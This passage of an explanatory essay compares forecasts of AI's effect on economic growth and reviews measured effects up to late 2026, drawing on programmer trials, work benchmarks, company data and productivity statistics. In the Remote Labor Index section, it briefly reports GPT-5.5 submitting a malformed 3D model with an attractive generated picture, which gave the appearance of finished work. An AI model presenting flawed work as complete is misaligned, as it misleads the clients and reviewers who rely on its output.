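Their central estimate is therefore 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. Exposure accounts for a factor of 3.0 in that gap, profitability for 2.2 and cost savings for 1.5. They got 0.07 points a year with the lowest value of every input and 1.24 with the highest.

Their correction for falling costs is convincing. Their higher exposure estimate is more doubtful, because AI may have an ability that a job requires and still not speed up most of the job. Combining Acemoglu's exposure estimate with their other inputs gives a gain of 2.3% over ten years, about three times his figure and a third of theirs.

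Goldman Sachs had published a more famous forecast a year earlier. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year, and could automate 18% of the world's work and 25% of work in the United States. They used a different method, but under the formula, if labour's share is again 57%, automating 18% of work at no cost would raise output by about 10%. A 7% gain would require achieving 68% of that increase.

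| Forecast | Tasks exposed | Share worth automating × cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% × 27% = 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% × 40% = 20% | 6.8% |
| Hatzius and colleagues, world | 18% | 68% (implied) | 7% |

Goldman's economists thus expected AI to affect a slightly smaller share of work worldwide than Acemoglu expected it to affect in the United States. The tenfold difference between their forecasts comes entirely from how much of the possible saving each expected firms to achieve.

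Hatzius and colleagues based their optimism largely on studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. In the median study, productivity per worker grew 2.6 percentage points a year faster at such companies. They applied gains of this size to workers who would keep their jobs and use AI for part of them. But early adopters may be unusually well run, so AI may not account for all of their extra growth. The forecast's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Goldman expected productivity in the countries it covers to grow 1.4 points a year faster, which would raise their output by about 15% in ten years, not 7%. Hatzius and colleagues do not explain the difference.

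### Comparisons with electricity and computers

Both teams checked their estimates against history. Aghion and Bunel found that annual productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% in Europe when factories switched to electricity in the 1920s, and from 1.4% to 2.2% in the United States during the computer boom that began in the late 1990s. If AI had a similar effect, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Growth later fell back in both cases, because a one-time reorganisation of work stops adding to growth once everyone has done it.

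History is less useful for predicting when AI will raise productivity, because the forecast depends on the starting date. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to give each machine its own motor in place of the central shaft that had driven them all. Aghion and Bunel counted thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and concluded that AI's effect was due within a few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put it in the 2050s.

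Goldman's estimate of 1.5 points a year for the United States likewise applied to a ten-year period that would begin once about half of businesses had adopted AI. Its economists left the gain out of their main forecasts in 2023. A later forecast that gave dates, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, predicted a boost of only 0.4 points in the United States by 2034.

### Newer forecasts

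Economists have since refined the method without changing the results much. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, modelled how savings in one industry lower costs in others. They also modelled how the industries that AI improves least become a larger share of the economy, as Baumol had observed. They expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, and raised this to between 0.3 and 0.9 in a newer version of the paper.

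The economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts, several by official bodies, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). An International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of Europe used Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and savings, but over five years instead of ten. It estimated a total gain of about 1% and found that regulation could reduce this by more than 30%. A study for the European Central Bank (ECB) used GPT-4 to assess nearly 17,000 tasks and estimated a gain of about 0.3 percentage points a year for the euro area.

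Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that about 40% of labour income is exposed to AI, a larger share than Acemoglu used, but keeps his figure of 23% for the share of exposed work worth automating. It estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, expects businesses' adoption of generative AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. The economy is projected to grow by 1.8% a year over that period.

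Haskel and Corrado base their forecast on investment instead of tasks. They extend recent trends in spending on software, data and related assets, and estimate how much that spending contributes to growth. Their central estimate, in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, is up to 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

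### Forecasts that assume human-level AI

A few economists have forecast growth assuming that AI will be able to do nearly all work. According to Cunningham, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in 2024 that growth would rise to about 18% a year if machines took over every task within 20 years. Wages would fall by about 85%, because workers would no longer be scarce once plentiful machines could do their jobs.

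In 2025, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published GATE, a model that links investment in computing to automation and growth. With its standard settings, the world economy is growing by 30% a year by 2035. GATE assumes a planner who invests whatever would be best for the population in the long run, which would have meant investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Real investors are less certain of the returns and have to compete for funds. Erdil did not expect such growth within ten years.

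The best evidence on what economists think about highly capable AI comes from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-term forecasts and 1.7% in long-term ones.

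Respondents also considered a scenario in which AI progresses extremely rapidly by 2030 and surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a forecast of 3.5% annual growth by 2050 in that scenario. About 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, equivalent to roughly 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth would own 80% of all wealth.

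| Forecast | Period | AI assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | Ten years from wide adoption | Office tasks of medium difficulty | US labour productivity: +1.5 points a year |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Ten years | Language models of 2023, at constant cost | US TFP: +0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Ten years | Similar tools, getting cheaper | TFP: +0.68 points a year |
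| ECB study, 2025 | Ten years | Generative AI tools | Euro area TFP: +0.3 points a year |
| IMF study, 2025 | Five years | The same tools as Acemoglu | European productivity: +0.2 points a year |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | To 2035 | Generative AI, with savings rising slowly | US productivity: +0.15 points a year |
| CBO, 2026 | 2026 to 2036 | Wider use of generative AI | US productivity: +0.1 points a year |
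| Haskel and Corrado, 2026 | Long run | Recent investment trends continue | US labour productivity: up to +1 point a year |
| Survey, 2026 | To 2050 | AI that surpasses people at many tasks by 2030 | US GDP growth of 3.5% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 20 years | AI that can do every task | GDP growth of 18% a year |
| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | To 2035 | AI that can do most tasks within two decades | World GDP growth of 30% a year |

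### How far the forecasts conflict

Low and high forecasts differ mostly because they assume different kinds of AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that low forecasts consider only recent models such as GPT-4, while high ones assume AGI. A forecaster can therefore accept Acemoglu's figure for the tools of 2023 and still expect explosive growth from machines that can replace people. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) treat an AGI revolution as a possibility separate from the OECD's main estimates.

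Even within the task method, the result depends heavily on how capable AI is assumed to be. Goldman's main estimate assumed that AI could do tasks about as hard as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. The boost would double to 2.9 points a year if AI could analyse the cost of medical care at every US hospital, and fall to 0.3 points if it could only skim a short article for the main point. By late 2026 AI systems could do much harder tasks than Goldman's main estimate assumed, though not reliably enough for many employers, so the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest.

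But better inputs alone can't turn a task-based forecast into one of explosive growth. If AI could do every task at no cost, the first three numbers in Acemoglu's formula would all be 100%, and the gain would be 57%, or about 4.6% a year for ten years. This is only a rough ceiling, because the formula is meant for small changes. The gain is limited because the formula counts only savings on the work people already do. It leaves out both the discoveries AI could make and the AI workers companies could build with their profits.

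Including AI's effect on discoveries brings the two kinds of forecast closer. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI would make office workers 30% more productive and that their work made up 60% of the economy, for a one-time gain of 18%. They also assumed that faster innovation would add a percentage point to growth every year. Output would then nearly double in 20 years, instead of rising by a third. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call 0.68 points a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on new ideas. That claim is too strong, since Aghion and Bunel also warned that a few large companies might block competition, and the low end of their range is 0.07 points.

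To reach Davidson's 30% a year, a forecaster with a low estimate would have to assume that AI can do almost all work, including physical work and research, and that its owners keep reinvesting in more of it. Someone who expects explosive growth could accept a low forecast by assuming that human-level AI arrives after the forecast period or that businesses take decades to adopt it. Goldman's estimated boost falls by about two thirds if adoption takes 30 years instead of ten. Needing people for a few essential tasks would have a similar effect.

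Much of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Anyone who expects it around 2050, as the median expert did in another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, can also expect AI to add less than a percentage point to growth until the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. If that happened and growth exploded soon afterwards, the CBO's projection would be badly wrong, because it runs to 2036 and isn't conditional on what AI can do.

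The economists surveyed expected growth of 3.5%, not 18% or 30%, even when they imagined AI that surpasses people at many tasks. Perhaps they thought bottlenecks would hold the economy back, or that too much work would be left for people because the AI surpassed them at many tasks but not all.

A median forecast also does not reflect unlikely outcomes with very large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If growth were 30% in that scenario and 2.3% otherwise, the probability-weighted average would be about 6%, even though the most likely result would be 2.3%. The expected value of AI therefore depends mainly on a scenario that most economists think is unlikely.

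### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for, so it can miss the benefits of free services. If a student replaces a $50-an-hour tutor with a free chatbot and learns just as well, measured spending falls even though the student is no worse off. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI could widen the gap between GDP and actual benefit, since the price of a digital service may approach zero even when its benefit is immense.

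Falling prices cause a related problem. Statisticians try to measure the quantity of goods and services by adjusting spending for changes in price. Suppose people buy 1,000 legal letters a year at $200 each, then AI cuts the price to $2 and they buy 10,000. Spending falls from $200,000 to $20,000. If statisticians record the fall in price, measured output rises tenfold. If they treat the AI letters as a new product and never compare the two prices, measured output falls by 90%. The Penn Wharton forecast leaves out new products and changes in quality, so it could understate AI's value even if its numbers are right.

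GDP also misses some investment, because statisticians count software and research but mostly leave out reorganisation and training, which may be a large part of the cost of adopting AI. If a company with 100 employees assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI, its sales may fall by 10% that year. The company then looks less productive, even though the ten are building something useful. When they return to their usual jobs and the new system starts to raise output, productivity appears to grow faster than it really does. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

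GDP can also overstate the benefits of AI. Acemoglu warns that some new uses of AI may have negative social value, and that a cost saving is not the same as an improvement in people's lives. For example, if two companies use AI to send each other longer legal threats, they may spend more without either being better off.

Benefits that GDP does not measure could easily be larger than the 0.07 or 0.1 percentage points a year in the lowest forecasts. Explosive growth would almost certainly still show up in GDP, because an economy that doubled every two or three years would need far more electricity, buildings and machines, all of which GDP counts.

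## Measured economic effects of AI up to late 2026

Most of the ten-year forecasts rest on experiments in which AI helped people finish a single task faster. Researchers have since looked for such gains in finished products, company earnings and national statistics, and so far have mostly found them to be smaller than in the experiments. The clearest evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

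### Experiments on single tasks

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial in which programmers had to write a small web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, took about 56% less time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 21 to 56% for controlled experiments on isolated programming tasks. Such tasks suit AI because they are short and don't depend on an existing program, whereas professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people rely on.

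*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

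The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39%. The programmers' mistake about their own speed may be the more important finding, because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking users how much time they save.

The trial also missed some of the work where AI might have helped most, a problem that has since become worse. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had kept tasks out of the trial when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

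METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

- The ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more.
- The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long tasks took.

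METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, estimated a 20% speed-up after making deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and programmers. The evidence is consistent with a slowdown in early 2025 and a modest gain a year later, but it can't show how large that gain was.

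Faster work isn't always more valuable. A programmer with AI may take on jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as a minor feature that few people will use. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced, but warned that respondents have trouble answering such questions accurately.

### Tests on paid work

Experiments with programmers measure how much AI helps a person, while other tests have AI do the whole task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test that uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o equalled or beat the human result on 13.7% of tasks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.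 When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, GPT-5 did so on 38.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 47%, CoinGeek reported.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company acknowledged that the test doesn't cover work that involves back-and-forth with other people. Artificial Analysis runs an independent version with newer models. By spring 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led it with 1,633 points, according to LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA*. The points rank models against one another, so they don't measure how often an employer would prefer a model's work to a professional's.

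The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on paid freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects worth $143,991 in total, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

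At launch, the best system passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%.

Part of the increase comes from better test conditions. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours, and a second AI agent criticised its drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. These conditions are closer to how a business would use AI, but they make it hard to tell how much of the sixfold rise came from better models.

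They also make the work fairly expensive. If Fable 5 used its whole budget every time, it would spend about $950 for each project that a client would accept:

$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950

Freelancers earned an average of $633 per project. Fable 5 usually finished below its budget, so the true cost is lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to pick out the good results.

Finding the flaws in AI work takes skill. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom as a 3D model and supply realistic pictures of it. It submitted a malformed model and an attractive picture from an image generator. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did.

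In late 2025 the best model matched professionals on almost half of GDPval's tasks, while the best system did so on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. The freelance projects probably involve more kinds of files, more specialised programs and more chances for error. The success rate does not fall on projects that take people longer, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The index leaves out physical work and any job that requires talking to the client, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers in general.

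### From code to finished software

Companies care about what their staff produce over months, which a test of single projects can't measure. A study by He and colleagues looked at a mid-sized software company that gave its programmers unlimited use of AI tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting).

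He and colleagues studied 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed in that time, so they compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

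That figure is uncertain because programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so programmers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. The gain was 44% in parts of the code created since 2022 but 12% in older parts, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The weak result for old code is consistent with METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers worked on mature projects.

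The extra code put pressure on reviewers. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end of the period, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests. Open-source programmers have also cut back on checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review.

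Code quality at the company did not fall suddenly. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, though this measure can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month, which is still small compared with a programmer's salary. The study did not measure the value of the added code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared each programmer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure of output rose for programmers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: automatic suggestions, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

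| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits thus came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so a large increase in one makes up for only a small shortfall in the other. This is some of the first direct evidence for the bottlenecks that Jones and others had included in their models. The comparison isn't a randomised trial, but before programmers adopted AI, they had followed the same trend as the programmers they were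 matched with.

Demirer and colleagues found that four app stores, including Apple's and Google's, have had more new apps since mid-2025, but that the total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

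Similarly, a study cited by Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. AI can increase the supply of books much more easily than the hours people spend reading.

### Adoption and earnings

Outside programming, most businesses have yet to adopt AI on the strictest measures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of US firms telling a Census Bureau survey they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. Most firms are small, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is probably higher.

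Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax, the same share as the year before. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits. The benefits could still have grown, because a company that earned an extra $1 million from AI last year and $50 million this year would count the same both times.

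Individuals' use of AI has generally risen too, although some recent surveys show a decline in use at work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). It's too early to tell whether the decline is a real reversal or a difference between surveys.

### Building data centres and using them

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the growth in AI developers' revenue as historically fast but notes that spending on computing has also reached record levels. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026. A single source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and extrapolate a full year's revenue from a shorter recent period.

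Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mainly for AI, up from $410 billion in 2025. If everything they bought lasted five years, the 2026 purchases would cost $145 billion a year, not counting electricity and staff. The two developers' combined revenue of about $135 billion would not quite cover that.

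This comparison is rough, because buildings last longer than five years and the four companies also use their computers for search, advertising and other customers. Revenue is also growing fast enough to change the result within a year. But the investors are clearly paying for benefits they expect later, so the size of the investment is not evidence of what AI has already added to the economy.

The investment nevertheless raises GDP straight away, because GDP counts a new data centre when a company builds it, even if it never makes a profit. The planned increase of $315 billion is about 1% of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. The four companies' contribution to US growth must be smaller than that, because they also build abroad and buy many chips made in Asia, and GDP excludes imports. Once spending stops rising, it no longer adds to growth, even if it stays at $725 billion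 a year.

Growth from using AI would last longer than growth from building its infrastructure, and would look different in the statistics. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, so total factor productivity is a better sign that people are getting more from what they already have. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break in total factor productivity growth. Computing equipment's share of all business equipment, however, has returned to its early-2000s level. So far, these national figures show the building of AI infrastructure more clearly than the benefits of using AI.

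The Lab tracks 12 signs of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it saw no evidence in seven of them, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. One of the two is the share of income going to the owners of capital, which began rising long before current AI systems existed.

### What the productivity statistics show

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

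AI can explain at most part of the faster growth, because the period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Growth also slowed as AI spread, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, the Polish newspaper Parkiet reports in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

Productivity figures for single quarters are a poor guide. ColoradoBiz reported that output per hour grew at a rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, and that economists credited AI investment with raising output while hiring slowed. For the fourth quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first gave a rate of 2.8%, which the Bureau later cut to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The Bureau raised its first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

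A revision of one percentage point is larger than the annual effect in almost all the task-based forecasts. Suppose programming makes up 2% of an economy's costs, and AI lets programmers finish 30% more software for the same money. Total output then rises by about 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect in these statistics. They can be used to rule out explosive growth, but not to distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from one several times higher.

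Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is only weak evidence of the shift in income towards computer owners that Nordhaus had looked for, because the rest of output goes to owners of all kinds of capital and natural resources.

GDP does not count consumer surplus, which is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI's consumer surplus in the United States reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up 54% in a year. The increase was about $60 billion, or 0.2% of US output. That is a substantial benefit to users of mostly free or cheap services, but adding it to GDP would not make growth explosive.

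### Young workers

Employment data may show an effect sooner, because a company can stop hiring before it has reorganised its work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment at 25,000 US firms, using payroll records covering 4.6 million workers in November 2022. From then until April 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 12% (3.8% a year) in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 7% (2.0% a year) in the least exposed.

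The effect is much smaller across workers of all ages combined, whose employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the workforce in the sample. Their employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and showed no clear pattern in those where people mainly work with it.

Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Several studies, all of which the Lab summarises, compare employers or industries in different ways:

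- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't.
- Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI.
- Lambert and Schindler also found less junior hiring in exposed jobs, but they could explain it by how suitable those jobs are for remote work.
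- Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell after ChatGPT's release, though part of the decline may have begun earlier.
- The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

The result from Yale is compatible with the others, because a loss among a few young workers hardly affects the total. The studies from Denmark and the United States are harder to reconcile. If AI were replacing junior staff, their jobs should disappear faster at the firms that use it most. The Danish result counts against that explanation, though employees may use AI whether or not their firm encourages it. The decline in jobs for young people in exposed occupations is well documented, but its cause is still disputed.

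### Why the gains shrink

Companies may need time to reorganise their work around AI, as factories did with electricity. In the study by He and colleagues, a programmer's output was 1.5 times its pre-AI level three months after starting to use AI, and twice its pre-AI level after nine months. But better models came out in the same months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of better tools, because an invented release date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A company could separate the two by giving randomly chosen teams the same model at different times and never upgrading it. If the early teams were still ahead a year later, practice and reorganisation would be the likely reason.

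Bottlenecks in review and demand have the most direct support, at least in software. Programmers write far more code, but reviewers can't keep up, releases have risen much less, and total use of new apps hasn't risen. A company could test whether review is a bottleneck by giving some teams extra reviewers and seeing if they release more. If they did but customers didn't use the software more, demand would be the obstacle, and faster programming would help little.

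For most other work, unreliability is a better explanation, since Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the freelance projects. People check AI's work largely because it makes mistakes, so reliability also affects the bottleneck in review. If a new model increased the number of releases within weeks, with no change in staff or procedures, its predecessors' errors were probably a large part of the problem, but if it increased only the amount of code, the problem had another main cause.

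Late or incomplete measurement could hide a modest gain in the national figures, but it can't explain why the use of new apps didn't rise, because Demirer and colleagues measured use directly from downloads and ratings. Similar counts for other work would help, such as how many insurance claims a company settles per employee and how many it has to reopen. App stores don't cover the software that companies write for themselves, so researchers would need records of how often staff use it and how much time it saves them.
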